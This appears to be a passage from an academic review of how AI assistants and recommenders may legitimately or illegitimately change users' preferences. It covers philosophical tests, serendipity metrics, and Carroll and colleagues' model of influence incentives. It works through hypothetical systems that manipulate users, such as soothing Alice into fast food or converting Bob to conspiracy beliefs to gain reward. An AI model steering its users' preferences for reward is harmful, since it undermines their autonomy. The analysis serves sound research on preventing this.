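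According to Pettigrew, many liberals accept that nobody is the sole author of their ends. They require only that people endorse their ends after reflecting on those ends and on how they formed them. Pettigrew observes that someone the government nudged into parenthood could meet this requirement. He objects to nudging people toward ends they would not have set for themselves because it lets the government, or any other actor with very significant power over people's lives, shape what they want. A company whose assistant plans the evenings of millions of people may well have that kind of power.

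### Weighing past, present and future selves

Asking people both before and after the change is a natural compromise, but Pettigrew shows with an invented example that it can fail too. A man without children values a life as a parent at 128 and a life without children at 120. If he adopts a child, he will value everything less, but he will still prefer being a parent (12) to not being one (8). He approves of adopting both before and after, and would slightly regret not adopting. Still, it seems better for him not to adopt, because a life he values at 120, even with a small regret, is better than one he will value at only 12.

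Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves who share one life. The present self chooses for all of them, so it should take a weighted average of the values they give to a possible life. Bernheim and colleagues' model of chosen preferences uses the same arithmetic to describe how people choose, whereas Pettigrew is arguing about how they should. If the present self has three quarters of the weight and the future self has one quarter, adopting is worth 99 and remaining without children is worth 120, so it would be wrong to nudge him toward adoption. Pettigrew's revised test allows a nudge only if the combined values favour the choice it encourages both before and after the change.

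A person can partly choose how much weight to give each of her past, present and future selves. Pettigrew thinks she must normally give every self some weight, except one whose values she finds morally abhorrent. She may owe more to a past self who made sacrifices for her, and she can give less weight to a future self in whom she doesn't recognize herself. The test therefore allows for discovering new interests, because a future self who loves dance normally counts even though she doesn't exist yet.

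That future self can also have too much influence. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a man values a life without children at 12 and life as a parent at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 once he had a child. With the same weights, adopting is worth 38 and staying childless 12, so the nudge is legitimate. The present self would need about 97 per cent of the weight to reverse this. A more effective manipulator would therefore do better on the test, which gives an assistant a reason to produce very strong new preferences in Alice. Suppose she now values a healthy life at 10 and a life of fast food at 2. If the assistant can make her value fast food at 40, that life is worth 11.5 by her present weighting and the soothing passes the test. If it can only raise the value to 30, that life is worth 9 and the soothing fails.

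Alice could prevent this by giving such a self very little weight, but the assistant would need to know she had done so. Pettigrew admits that these weights are hard to discover and that many people have never set them. Carroll and colleagues add that people who reset their weights at every decision may end up with inconsistent plans. Weighing the selves is a good way to settle conflicts between preferences that are all a person's own, but it doesn't establish whether each preference is the person's own. A later section covers attempts to turn tests like these into formal training objectives.

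### Mina's two histories

In January, Mina likes concerts and dinners with friends and has no view about dance. Her assistant makes no false statements in either history, and we assume that in June she says she is happy with her evenings.

| Test | History A: dance | History B: crime series |
|---|---|---|
| Prior endorsement | No clear answer, since she can't picture it | Fails if she would have objected to losing her other evenings |
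| Retrospective endorsement | Passes | Passes |
| Higher-order desire | Passes if she likes being someone who dances | Fails if she wishes she wanted to go out; no answer if she never thinks about it |
| Process | Passes if the reasons helped her to judge for herself | Fails if she lost interest because the options disappeared |
| Better off as judged by herself | Probably passes | Depends on whether full information would revive her old interests |

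Retrospective endorsement doesn't distinguish the two histories. Prior endorsement gives a reason to object to B, but if the assistant had needed a clear yes in advance, it would also have had to leave out the dance performance. B may fail Sunstein's test if Mina has only forgotten how much she liked concerts. But if her tastes have changed, she could know everything about the evenings she missed and still prefer the crime series.

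A few extra facts could reverse these results. If Mina had wanted quiet evenings for years, B passes the tests of prior endorsement and higher-order desire. If the assistant in A selected its reasons only because they made her say yes, A may fail the process test while passing every other test. In a similar example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories until an AI system has turned him into a believer. The influence can seem desirable if the story changes but the mathematical structure stays the same. Knowing what people approve of before and after a change therefore isn't enough to decide whether the change was legitimate.

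It would help to ask Mina in January about the assistant's methods instead of about dance. She could say whether she wants it to show her unfamiliar things and give honest reasons for suggesting them, and whether it may drop things she likes because her response to them is harder to predict. She can answer both questions without knowing what she will discover, and her answers would probably favour A over B. But the permission has to be fairly specific. If Alice had agreed only that her assistant should keep her happy, it could have claimed that she had consented to being soothed.

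### Telling a real change from noise

All of these tests, except perhaps the one based on process, depend on what people think at a particular time, and people's answers may vary even when no assistant is trying to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. They made 60 choices per session, in up to five sessions that were on average about 45 hours apart. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the facts and patients reordered so that people would not remember them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

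On average, 6 to 20 per cent of a person's answers to a repeated comparison differed from that person's usual answer. People were most consistent when nearly all the facts favoured one patient. Someone who tossed a coin every time would differ from their own most common answer about 34 to 38 per cent of the time over three to five sessions. So for the hardest comparisons, people departed from their usual answer more than half as often as someone tossing a coin would.

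Some of this inconsistency followed a pattern. People were less consistent when they found a comparison difficult and when they took more facts into account. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, and found that the models agreed slightly less often the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12). Some people, including the most consistent group, came to rely more on the fact that mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they really thought, or they may have been tired and taking a shortcut. An AI system should follow their later answers only in the first case. The choices fit both explanations, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that systems need to learn people's reasons as well as their choices.

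These were hypothetical choices by laypeople over about a week, so the percentages may not apply to how Mina spends her evenings. But in her case too, repeating questions within a session would show how much her answers vary before her views have had time to change. The figure of 6 to 20 per cent combines repeats within a session with repeats across sessions, so it can't show how much of the variation came from each. Researchers testing an assistant could report the two separately and ask people to explain their answers.

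## Novelty, unexpectedness and serendipity, and how they are measured

Researchers who build recommender systems have mostly left aside the question of whose preference it is and asked whether a suggestion was a good find, which is easier to measure. They started asking this because an accurate system can be useless. *On Unexpectedness in Recommender Systems* (Adamopoulos and Tuzhilin, 2014) gives the example of a shop that recommends milk and bread. The shop will predict its customers' purchases very well, but they would have bought both anyway.

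Serendipity means that an item is both unexpected and valuable to the user. It is easy to confuse with novelty, diversity and unexpectedness. Novelty is how different an item is from what a user, or the whole community of users, has already seen. Diversity is how different the items in a set are from one another, so a single item can't have it. Vargas and Castells draw this distinction in *Rank and Relevance in Novelty and Diversity Metrics for Recommender Systems* (2011). Unexpectedness, in Adamopoulos and Tuzhilin's sense, is how far an item departs from what a particular user expects the system to suggest.

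Their invented film fan, John Doe, mostly watches action and adventure. A new film by one of his favourite action directors is novel, but he was probably waiting for it. An old action film in which that director acts may surprise him even if he has known the film for years, so it can be unexpected without being novel. The latest romance is novel and might be serendipitous, though he may well dislike it. Ge, Delgado-Battenfeld and Jannach (2010), in *Beyond Accuracy*, add the example of a comedy in a list of action films. It makes the list more diverse, but it won't surprise anyone if action fans often like comedies. Their example of serendipity is a documentary that an action fan didn't expect to see in his list, watched, and found interesting.

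### One list of ten proposals

Suppose Mina's assistant gives her a list of ten proposals for the next two weeks. A baseline recommender, which suggests only the kinds of evening she has accepted before, would have included six of them.

| Proposal | Share of users who have taken it up | Novelty in bits | Would the baseline suggest it? | Useful to Mina? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four crime series | 1 in 4 each | 2 each | Yes | Yes |
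| Two concerts | 1 in 16 each | 4 each | Yes | Yes |
| Dance performance | 1 in 64 | 6 | No | Yes |
| Bat walk in the park | 1 in 256 | 8 | No | Yes |
| Pottery evening | 1 in 64 | 6 | No | No |
| Chess club | 1 in 16 | 4 | No | No |

The novelty column uses a formula from *Solving the apparent diversity-accuracy dilemma of recommender systems* (2008). If $u$ is the number of users and $k_i$ is the number who have taken up item $i$, its novelty is

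$$I_i = \log_2 \frac{u}{k_i}$$

This equals $-\log_2$ of the item's popularity. An item that half of users have taken up gets 1 bit, an item that one in 1,024 has taken up gets 10 bits, and each halving of popularity adds a bit. The novelty of a list is the average over its items, which is 4 bits for Mina's list.

The formula measures how rare an item is among all users, which may have little to do with how new it is to a particular user. Murakami, Mori and Orihara (2007), in *Metrics for evaluation of Serendipity of recommendation list*, give the example of television programmes about the board games go and shogi. Few people watch them, so they score high on novelty, but a viewer who watches them every week will not be surprised to see them recommended. The formula also ignores whether the user likes the item. Vargas and Castells correct this by counting an item's novelty only to the extent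 that the user is likely to see it and like it. If Mina reads the whole list, the pottery evening and the chess club no longer count, and the average falls from 4 bits to 3.

For diversity, the common measure is the average distance between the items in the list:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(i,j)$$

Here $n$ is the number of items and $d(i,j)$ is the distance between items $i$ and $j$. If we set the distance at 0 for two evenings of the same kind and 1 for any other two, Mina's list has 45 pairs, of which 7 are of the same kind (six pairs of crime series and one pair of concerts), so its diversity is 38/45, or 0.84. A list of ten evenings of different kinds would score 1, the maximum, even if she would hate all of them.

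Adamopoulos and Tuzhilin start from a set of items that the user expects, and measure the distance $\delta_i$ of each candidate from that set, for example as the average distance to its members. More distance is better only up to a point, because people find very remote items irrelevant. In one version of their model, the value of a recommendation is

$$U_i = q\,r_i - \lambda\,|\delta_i - \delta^*|$$

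where $r_i$ is the rating that stands for the item's quality, $\delta^*$ is the distance the user likes best, and $q$ and $\lambda$ are the weights she gives to quality and to getting that distance right. Let Mina's $\delta^*$ be 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, with $q = 1$ and $\lambda = 4$, and suppose the system predicts a rating of 4 for three evenings. A crime series at distance 0 is worth 2, and so is a pottery evening at distance 1. The dance performance, at distance 0.6, is worth 3.6.

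When Adamopoulos and Tuzhilin tested the model on stored ratings of films and books, its lists were more unexpected than those of standard methods and no less accurate. However, they had to guess what people expected and how much surprise they liked. They took each person's preferred distance to be the average distance of the items that person had already rated. This average estimates how adventurous people had been, but some may have wanted to be more adventurous than the old recommendations allowed.

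Serendipity combines the last two columns of the table. Let $R$ be the recommended list, $P$ the items that the baseline would suggest, and $G$ the items the user finds useful. Then

$$S = \frac{|(R \setminus P) \cap G|}{|R|}$$

This serendipity score is the share of the list that is both missing from the baseline's suggestions and useful. Four of Mina's ten proposals are unexpected and two of those are useful, so the list scores 2/10, or 0.2. Adamopoulos and Tuzhilin use this version, which divides by the length of the list. Ge and colleagues introduced the idea of subtracting a baseline's list and then checking usefulness, but their printed formula divides by the number of unexpected items, so the same list would score 2/4, or 0.5. Serendipity scores from two papers are therefore not directly comparable unless both use the same denominator.

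The earlier formula by Murakami and colleagues also takes account of how confident the system was:

$$S' = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \max\big(P(s_i) - \mathrm{prim}(s_i),\, 0\big)\cdot \mathrm{isrel}(s_i)$$

$L$ is the length of the list, $P(s_i)$ is the probability the system gave that the user would choose item $s_i$, $\mathrm{prim}(s_i)$ is the probability the baseline gave, and $\mathrm{isrel}(s_i)$ is 1 if the item suits the user and 0 if not. If the assistant gave the dance performance a probability of 0.6 and the bat walk 0.3, and the baseline gave both 0, the list scores 0.09. The dance performance adds more to the score than the bat walk because the assistant gave it a higher probability.

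### The score depends on the baseline

The serendipity score depends on the baseline, even when Mina's list and her opinion of it stay the same. Suppose the researchers replace the baseline with one that suggests anything more than one user in ten has taken up. It would suggest the four crime series but not the concerts, so six proposals now count as unexpected. Four of those are useful, so the score doubles to 0.4. If the researchers instead use a more sophisticated baseline that also takes into account that fans of Mina's favourite composer tend to book this dance performance, only three proposals are unexpected, and of those only the bat walk is useful. The score then drops to 0.1.

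For two weeks, Murakami and colleagues recorded what 46 television viewers watched or wished they had watched, and in a later week they sent each viewer a daily list of 20 programmes. The most surprising of the three methods they compared weighted keywords in the programme descriptions, much as a spam filter does. On average it scored 0.19 against a baseline that matched viewers' favourite genres, 0.36 against one that matched their favourite performers, and 0.09 against one that matched their usual viewing times. The size of the score therefore meant little by itself. But the three methods ranked in the same order under every baseline, and viewers' own answers about which programmes were unexpected gave that order too. Scores of this kind can be a fair guide to which of several systems surprises people more, as long as researchers use the same baseline for all of them.

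An expected set causes the same difficulty. Adamopoulos and Tuzhilin first counted a film as expected if the user had rated it or another film in its series, which gave an average of 517 expected films per user in one dataset. When they added films with, for example, the same director, genre and period, the average rose to 1,127, so a rule that the users never saw made hundreds more films per person count as expected.

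### What users reported

All these formulas assume that unexpected and useful suggestions are good for people. *Investigating Serendipity in Recommender Systems Based on Real User Feedback* (Kotkov, Konstan and colleagues, 2018) tested this on MovieLens, a website that recommends films. The researchers emailed 2,305 active users, and 475 gave usable answers about 2,146 films. Each person answered questions about up to five films they had recently rated 3.5 stars or higher. The researchers chose the least popular of these because people were more likely to have discovered them on the site.

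A study of MovieLens users combined two kinds of novelty with four kinds of unexpectedness to get eight definitions of serendipity. A film was novel if the user had first heard of it from MovieLens, or if MovieLens had influenced the decision to watch it. It was unexpected if the user hadn't expected to enjoy it, would not normally have discovered that type of film alone, found it different from their usual films, or was surprised that MovieLens had picked it. Users also said whether they were glad they had watched the film and whether it had broadened their preferences.

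Under seven of the eight definitions, people were more likely to say that serendipitous films had broadened their preferences. Based on the regression coefficients, the odds of a higher answer on the five-point scale were 2.7 to 5.3 times those for other films. Serendipity made no significant difference to whether people were glad they had watched a film under any of the eight definitions. One kind of unexpectedness, taken alone, reduced satisfaction. The odds of a higher satisfaction rating were about 60 per cent lower when people hadn't expected to enjoy the film.

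The result on broadening is weak evidence, because someone who has just called a film different from what she usually watches will easily agree that it widened her interests. Nobody checked whether these people later watched a wider range of films. The null result on satisfaction is also weak evidence. People had rated all the films well, which left little room for serendipity to increase satisfaction, and Kotkov and colleagues made so many comparisons that they used a very strict threshold for significance (p below 0.0005). The data are compatible with a moderate benefit.

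A larger study on a Chinese shopping app did find a link between serendipity and satisfaction. In *How Serendipity Improves User Satisfaction with Recommendations?* (2019), Chen, Yang and colleagues showed each participant one recommended product on Mobile Taobao and immediately asked nine questions about it. The analysis included 2,348 of the 3,039 participants. With the other answers in the model held fixed, serendipity had a standardized weight of 0.305 on satisfaction and 0.161 on the intention to buy. The first figure means that people who rated serendipity one standard deviation higher were about a third of a point more satisfied on a five-point scale. The link was slightly stronger for people with more curious personalities.

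Chen and colleagues call these relationships causal, but each person gave all nine answers at the same time, and someone in a good mood may answer all of them generously. Their question also used a common Chinese word that means a pleasant surprise, so people who agreed with it had already said they were pleased. Kotkov and colleagues asked about the components separately and let people report a surprise without approving of it. This difference in wording could explain much of the disagreement between the two studies.

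Chen and colleagues also assigned participants at random to one of four algorithms, which is stronger evidence. The algorithm they designed for serendipity did best on satisfaction and intention to buy, but it also did best on relevance and timeliness, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people liked it because it surprised them. Timeliness predicted a pleasant surprise better than unexpectedness did (0.369 against 0.234), which is relevant to proactive assistants because they can choose when to make a suggestion.

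The algorithm that recommended the most-clicked product had the lowest average satisfaction, yet shoppers found its suggestions the most unexpected. Under the novelty formula, such a product has the lowest score in the shop, and it would also count as expected when compared with a baseline that suggests popular items. Shoppers presumably found it unexpected because they had grown used to recommendations that fitted them, and this one had nothing to do with them.

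People may also judge a system as a whole differently from its individual suggestions. Both teams describe an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which 21 people tried a music recommender built for serendipity. They rated its suggestions lower than those of an accurate system, but most of them preferred to use the serendipitous one. An assistant that learns only from ratings of individual suggestions would not detect this preference.

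### Language models as finders and judges of surprises

Because surveys are slow and expensive, researchers have tried using language models to judge whether a suggestion would be serendipitous for a given user. *Exploring the Potential of LLMs for Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) compares the models' judgments with users' own answers. Without any examples, GPT-4 and one of Alibaba's Qwen models agreed with users about twice as well as the best conventional formula, as measured by correlation, but the formulas agreed with users poorly. A smaller Qwen model given five examples scored 10.5 per cent on data from Taobao, where 100 per cent would be perfect agreement, and the paper describes this as a strong result. These models are several generations old, so current ones may do better.

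Alibaba has gone further by using language models to find such items. *Bursting Filter Bubble* (Xi, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes its system, SERAL, which supplies suggestions for the Taobao home page. One language model condenses a shopper's long history into a short profile. A second, much smaller model uses the profile to write the title of a product that might surprise and please the shopper. The system then searches the catalogue for matches and stores the results for up to 24 hours, because language models are too slow to run while a page loads. To train the small model, the engineers had it propose several products, had a stronger language model score each from 1 to 6 for serendipity, and rewarded the higher-scoring ones. Human annotators, not the shoppers themselves, decided the close cases.

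To label training data from millions of shoppers without surveying them, Alibaba counted an item as serendipitous if the shopper clicked on it and its product category had not appeared in their recommendations on the last ten days on which they visited. For the live tests, the engineers loosened the unfamiliarity rule so that a new brand or seller was enough, even in a familiar category.

In a two-week trial, SERAL raised clicks on unfamiliar items by 29.56 per cent compared with an older version of the system that already encouraged serendipity. The share of unfamiliar items among everything shown also rose, from 18.33 to 24.03 per cent, a relative increase of 31 per cent. If the total number of items shown stayed about the same, SERAL showed many more unfamiliar items and people still clicked on each one about as often as before. This is difficult because the best candidates usually run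 out first. Total purchases fell by 0.71 per cent.

Xi and colleagues then spent four months comparing shoppers who had the full system with a small group who got no help with serendipity. Purchases were 0.98 per cent higher with the system, and the number of people who scrolled past more than 200 items was 3.04 per cent higher. Four months is unusually long for such a trial, and the results suggest that variety didn't reduce sales. Xi and colleagues interpret the extra scrolling as a better experience for users, but it could also mean that more people had to scroll a long way to find something they wanted. A short survey of both groups would have helped to show which explanation was right.

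### Exploration that teaches the system, and discovery that serves the user

A system may show a user an unfamiliar item to learn from her response. It may also do so because there is already good reason to expect that she would value the item.

These motives often coincide, but they don't have to. If Mina has swum every Sunday for years and her assistant has no record of it, proposing a swim is exploration for the assistant, but she discovers nothing. If thousands of people with her tastes have loved a certain string quartet, the assistant can propose it with confidence and she may make a real discovery, while the assistant learns very little. If Mina were going to cancel the service tonight and the company were going to delete its records, an exploratory proposal would have no purpose, because nobody would use what her response revealed, but it would still be worth proposing something she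 would be glad of.

Exploration can benefit other people, which makes its value hard to measure. In an ordinary experiment on a recommender, engineers show uncertain items to one group of users and compare that group with a control group. But if the first group makes an unknown item popular, the system will start recommending it to the control group too, and the difference disappears. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) solves this by dividing the catalogue as well as the users, so that, for instance, 5 per cent of users explore 5 per cent of the items. The engineers then count the items that receive more than a set number of positive responses after the exploration, over seven days for short-term growth of the catalogue and over three months for long-term growth.

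*Online Matching* (2023), published two months later, used the same design on roughly ten million recently uploaded videos. The engineers divided the videos into ten slices and gave one slice to 6 per cent of the traffic. The usable catalogue grew, and overall engagement fell by 0.05 per cent. A large video service can use this design to give new videos a chance with little loss of engagement, and future viewers may benefit.

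"Long-term value" in this work therefore means mainly a better catalogue. The experiments don't show whether the people who watched the uncertain videos discovered anything, and a tiny average loss could hide a larger loss for some of them. The Taobao trial comes closer to testing value for users, but it measured clicks, purchases and scrolling.

Experiments by a personal assistant would also burden users differently. A video service can spread its experiments over millions of people and thousands of items, most of which people skip in a second. Mina's assistant makes one proposal a day, so if one in ten is an experiment, she gives up about three evenings' suggestions a month. The assistant learns mostly about her, and it can use what it learns to find things she would value or to work out which reasons she finds hard to refuse.

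### What the scores leave out

A serendipity score would partly capture what went wrong in history B, where crime series slowly took over Mina's evenings. After the first few series, a baseline would predict the rest, and the score would fall toward zero. But the score would also fall in history A. By June, Mina goes to a dance class twice a week, so any baseline that uses her habits will suggest dance. Her discovery of dance therefore added to the score only once, in February. An assistant that gave her a new enthusiasm every month, each of which she dropped within weeks, would score far better than one that helped her find a lasting interest.

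The score also depends on a judgment of usefulness, which usually comes from clicks, purchases or ratings, and the system can influence all of these. If the assistant gives Mina a flattering reason for the pottery evening and she says yes, three of her ten proposals now count as unexpected and useful. The list's serendipity rises from 0.2 to 0.3 although the list hasn't improved. Vargas and Castells explicitly state the underlying assumption, made to keep their model simple, that users always choose relevant items they see and never choose irrelevant ones. This is reasonable for a list of film titles, but much less so for an assistant that argues for its proposals and offers to do the booking.

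A system can also influence the other half of the score, because what people expect depends on what it has shown them. Under Alibaba's definition, a product category becomes unfamiliar again once it has been absent for ten days on which the user visited. An assistant that used this rule could stop suggesting concerts, which Mina has always liked, and suggest one two weeks later. If she clicked, the suggestion would count as a surprise, just as a real discovery would. Xi and colleagues don't report anything like this at Taobao.

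Finally, a score for today's list doesn't measure what Mina will want next month. She might remember the pottery evening she declined and take a class in the autumn, while the bat walk she enjoyed might have no lasting effect. Even the MovieLens question about broadened preferences recorded only what people believed about themselves on the day of the survey.

### Repeated surveys and delayed ratings

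Researchers could reply that these are faults of timing, which they can correct by asking people more than once. Kotkov and colleagues say the ideal study of films would ask about novelty and unexpectedness before people watch and about relevance afterwards. For Mina, the researchers would ask before the dance performance whether she had heard of it and expected to enjoy it, ask the next morning how it was, and ask three months later whether she was still glad and what she would now like to do with a free evening. They could also have the assistant withhold some of its unexpected proposals at random to see how people's interests develop without them.

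This would be a large improvement. Asking people beforehand would prevent them from misremembering what they expected. Their later answers would distinguish a lasting interest from a pleasant evening, and would show whether an assistant was prompting a new enthusiasm every month. A suggestion that Mina accepted but regretted by the next morning would no longer count as a success.

Asking people about a suggestion at two different times is difficult. MovieLens lets people save films to a watch list, so Kotkov and colleagues considered asking one set of questions when a user saved a film and another when the user rated it. They decided against this because few people used the list, and those who did mostly saved films they already expected to enjoy, so the study would have missed many of the surprises. They used a single survey instead, and fewer than a quarter of the people they emailed responded.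 People who have lost interest in an assistant are probably the least likely to answer follow-up questions three months later. Researchers would also have to allow for ordinary inconsistency in people's answers, which Keswani and colleagues found to be considerable even within about a week.

Surveying users later also doesn't make their answers independent of the assistant. Alice, whose assistant soothed her into eating fast food, would rate it excellent after three months, and probably after three years. Repeated surveys would help in her case mainly by preserving her first answer, so somebody could see how far her standards had moved and ask why.

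If researchers use the answers only to check an assistant trained without them, the assistant gains no reward by changing them. But if the designers add the three-month rating to the reward, they extend the assistant's optimization horizon to three months, and anything it does in that time to make Mina easier to please will increase its reward.

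## Why optimization can reward changing the user

If an assistant earns more reward when Mina is easy to please, training can teach it to make her easier to please, even though nobody designed it to do so. The computer scientist Stuart Russell popularized this argument in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he applied it to social media. Designers typically train a feed to maximize clicks, and Russell argues that it can get more of them by changing users' preferences to make their clicks more predictable than by only learning what each user likes. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. Computing's *Social media* reports that he repeated the argument in his BBC Reith Lectures, where he called these algorithms more successful than any dictator in history at changing what people take in.

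The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A system's suggestions can influence what users prefer.
2. Some preferences are easier to predict or satisfy than others, so users who have them produce more reward.
3. Designers reward the system for what happens over many steps, including the steps after a preference has changed.
4. Training can find a policy that brings the change about.
5. So training will tend to produce systems that move users toward preferences that are easier to predict or satisfy.

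A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes Russell's passage and questions whether feeds influence preferences. A feed that introduces someone to a new YouTube channel makes her later clicks more predictable, but she may only have learned that the channel exists, which changes her beliefs and not her tastes. That difference matters a great deal to Mina, but the reward rises by the same amount either way. Russell's argument therefore applies to any lasting change in how users respond, and "preferences" in the conclusion has to be read that broadly. There is also direct evidence that language models can shift opinions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a randomized experiment in which writing with an opinionated model shifted people's views on policy, and another study in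 which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20 per cent for at least two months.

Optimization can reward changing a user's preferences if the system could bring about two preferences that yield different rewards. This doesn't depend on Russell's claim about extreme views, which could turn out to be false, or on predictability being the same as reward. A user who predictably ignores everything gives a feed no reward. But a love of crime series, of which there are hundreds, is very unlikely to produce exactly as many accepted suggestions as a love of bat walks. The preference that is easier to satisfy will often be for whatever the system has in good supply, which need not be anything political.

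Many recommenders only predict the next response, so the premise about reward over many steps seems false of them. However, it can be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Carroll and colleagues discuss a recommender that predicts how long a user will watch during the whole session and shows the video with the highest prediction, as YouTube did in 2016. It chooses one video at a time, but the session's watch time depends on everything that happens later in the session, including any effect the video has on the user. Engineers then retrain the predictor on the sessions that these choices produced, and repeat. If the predictions are accurate enough, this loop converges on the policy that reinforcement learning would have found. The system then effectively optimizes over the longest period its metric covers. Real predictions are less accurate, and real services also filter and reorder their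 lists, which may weaken the effect.

The forum post's best objection is to the premise that training can find the influencing policy. Making people more predictable is hard, so any gain might be too small to distinguish from noise, and showing people what they already like would gain far more. One reply is that a large service learns from enough users to detect small gains, and that a policy can serve present tastes while shifting them, as the assistant in history B did with crime series. This makes the premise plausible for some systems, but it doesn't show that training had found such policies for feeds by 2019. Russell's list of consequences, which includes the resurgence of fascism, goes well beyond what his premises support.

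### A decision process in which the user changes

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning with a Markov decision process, a model in which a system acts, the world moves to a new state, and one fixed reward function scores each step. Carroll and colleagues extend it to users who change. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process is

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

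Here $S$ is the set of states of the outside world, such as Mina's calendar, and $A$ is the set of actions, such as the proposals the assistant can make. $\Theta$ is the set of the user's possible cognitive states. A cognitive state $\theta$ covers everything about her that affects how she evaluates an action, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ is the value that a user in cognitive state $\theta$ gives to action $a$ when it takes the world from $s$ to $s'$. The transition function $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$, taken in states $s$ and $\theta$, leads to world state $s'$ and cognitive state $\theta'$, so a single proposal can change both Mina's evening and how she will judge the next proposal.

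The model doesn't settle which standard should count. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning in effect use the standard of the moment, because each click comes from the user as she is when she clicks. Over a horizon of $H$ steps they maximize

$$U = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \cdots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward and compare it with seven other objectives, which a later section covers. One could instead treat the user's cognitive state as part of the state of the world and use the ordinary model. They reply that this either adopts the real-time reward without defending it or leaves open which objective to use.

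As the baseline for judging influence, Carroll and colleagues use a do-nothing policy $\pi_0$, which never acts. A policy influences the user if it changes the probabilities of the courses her cognitive state could take. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ does this:

$$P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi^*) \neq P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_0)$$

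If even one optimal policy leaves the user on the course she would have taken anyway, there is no influence incentive. But the definition does include side effects. Suppose designers rewarded a system for making its suggestions as random as possible, and random suggestions happened to change people's tastes. That would count as an influence incentive, although the changed tastes add nothing to the reward. A system steers the user only if it changes her because the change serves its objective. The definition of an influence incentive doesn't depend on whether the influence is good or bad, so a good language tutor has one too.

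Doing nothing is easy to define for an assistant because it can stay silent, but a feed has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues define doing nothing as showing ordinary news, which they expect a feed based on upvotes to do. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob's numbers

Bob, the convert to conspiracy theories, shows how an influence incentive arises. At each step the system either shows him conspiracy content or leaves him alone. While he is his original self, he values being left alone at 10 and the content at −100. One exposure makes him a believer, and he remains one as long as the content continues. The believer values the content at 100 and being left alone at −100. These are the totals under the real-time reward:

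| Steps counted | Leave Bob alone | Show the content every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Converting Bob yields a higher total reward when the designers optimize over three or more steps. If they use a discount factor instead of a fixed number of steps, converting him yields more whenever the factor is above 0.55, and a factor of 0.55 is very short-sighted.

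Carroll and colleagues then give another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she is energized, she values nudges at 100 and wants the trainer to give them even when she is too tired to welcome them. Many people would be glad of this trainer but appalled by Bob's feed. If those reactions are right, any rule that uses only states, probabilities and rewards will be wrong about at least one of the two cases, because it must treat them alike. The numbers leave out morally important facts, such as whether the conspiracy theories are false. Designers have to supply those facts, because learned rewards may not contain them.

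Lowering Bob's numbers would not stop the real-time reward from favoring his conversion over a long enough horizon. Defenders of that reward may say that if he truly dreads becoming a believer, his original self should value the first exposure at far less than −100. But even at −10,000, converting him gives a higher total reward than leaving him alone once the horizon reaches 113 steps. He could lower the number again, but if we let him choose his numbers to get the result he wants, we have no clear reason to forbid the believer to do the same, and the two would keep adjusting their numbers forever.

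The real-time reward can even favour influence that the user opposes both before and after it. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a person values being left alone at 5 and an intervention at 0. After the intervention, she values being left alone at 25 and further intervention at 20. At either time she would prefer the system to stop. But continued intervention yields 20 per step, while leaving her alone from the start yields only 5, so over a long horizon the system should keep intervening until the last step. Similarly, an assistant could increase its reward by making a user more generous with her approval in general, even if she would prefer no suggestions.

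### How the horizon changes the incentive

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result that covers Bob's case. Their Theorem 1 concerns a finite model with no chance events and two cognitive states, in which a particular action moves the user from the original state to the other one and nothing moves her back. If some policy earns more reward per step after the change, on average over the long run, than the best policy that never changes her, then every optimal policy changes her once the horizon is long enough. This is because making the change loses a fixed amount of reward, while the gain grows with every further step and eventually exceeds that loss.

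Real people can change back or stop using the product. A theorem about optimal policies also doesn't establish whether training will find one. Still, the condition is worrying because it requires only a lasting difference in average reward.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, since a system trained to look two steps ahead can't learn a plan that takes five. It also makes influence more worthwhile by allowing more time to make up for the initial loss of reward. But it can also discourage influence by including harm that appears only later. Only this last effect mattered for the assistant that sent three notifications an evening until its user muted it.

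In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a misleading headline brings more reward at first than ordinary news but leaves the reader disillusioned. Suppose a trusting reader values news at 2 and clickbait at 3, but after one piece of clickbait she permanently values news at 1 and clickbait at 0. A system that looks one step ahead shows clickbait because its immediate reward is higher. Over ten steps, showing clickbait once and then switching to news yields 12, while showing only news yields 20. The best plan yields 21 by showing news nine times and then clickbait, when no later steps remain for the loss of trust to affect. If the system makes a new ten-step plan after every step, the final step is always nine steps away, so it keeps showing news.

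According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that longer horizons could also let a system discover how to build addictive habits, which take longer to form than a single click. There may be no safe length in between. In one of their constructed examples, influencing the user increases total reward only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Engineers who tested only horizons of 5 and 20 would wrongly conclude that there was no problem.

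### An incentive can exist without being acted on

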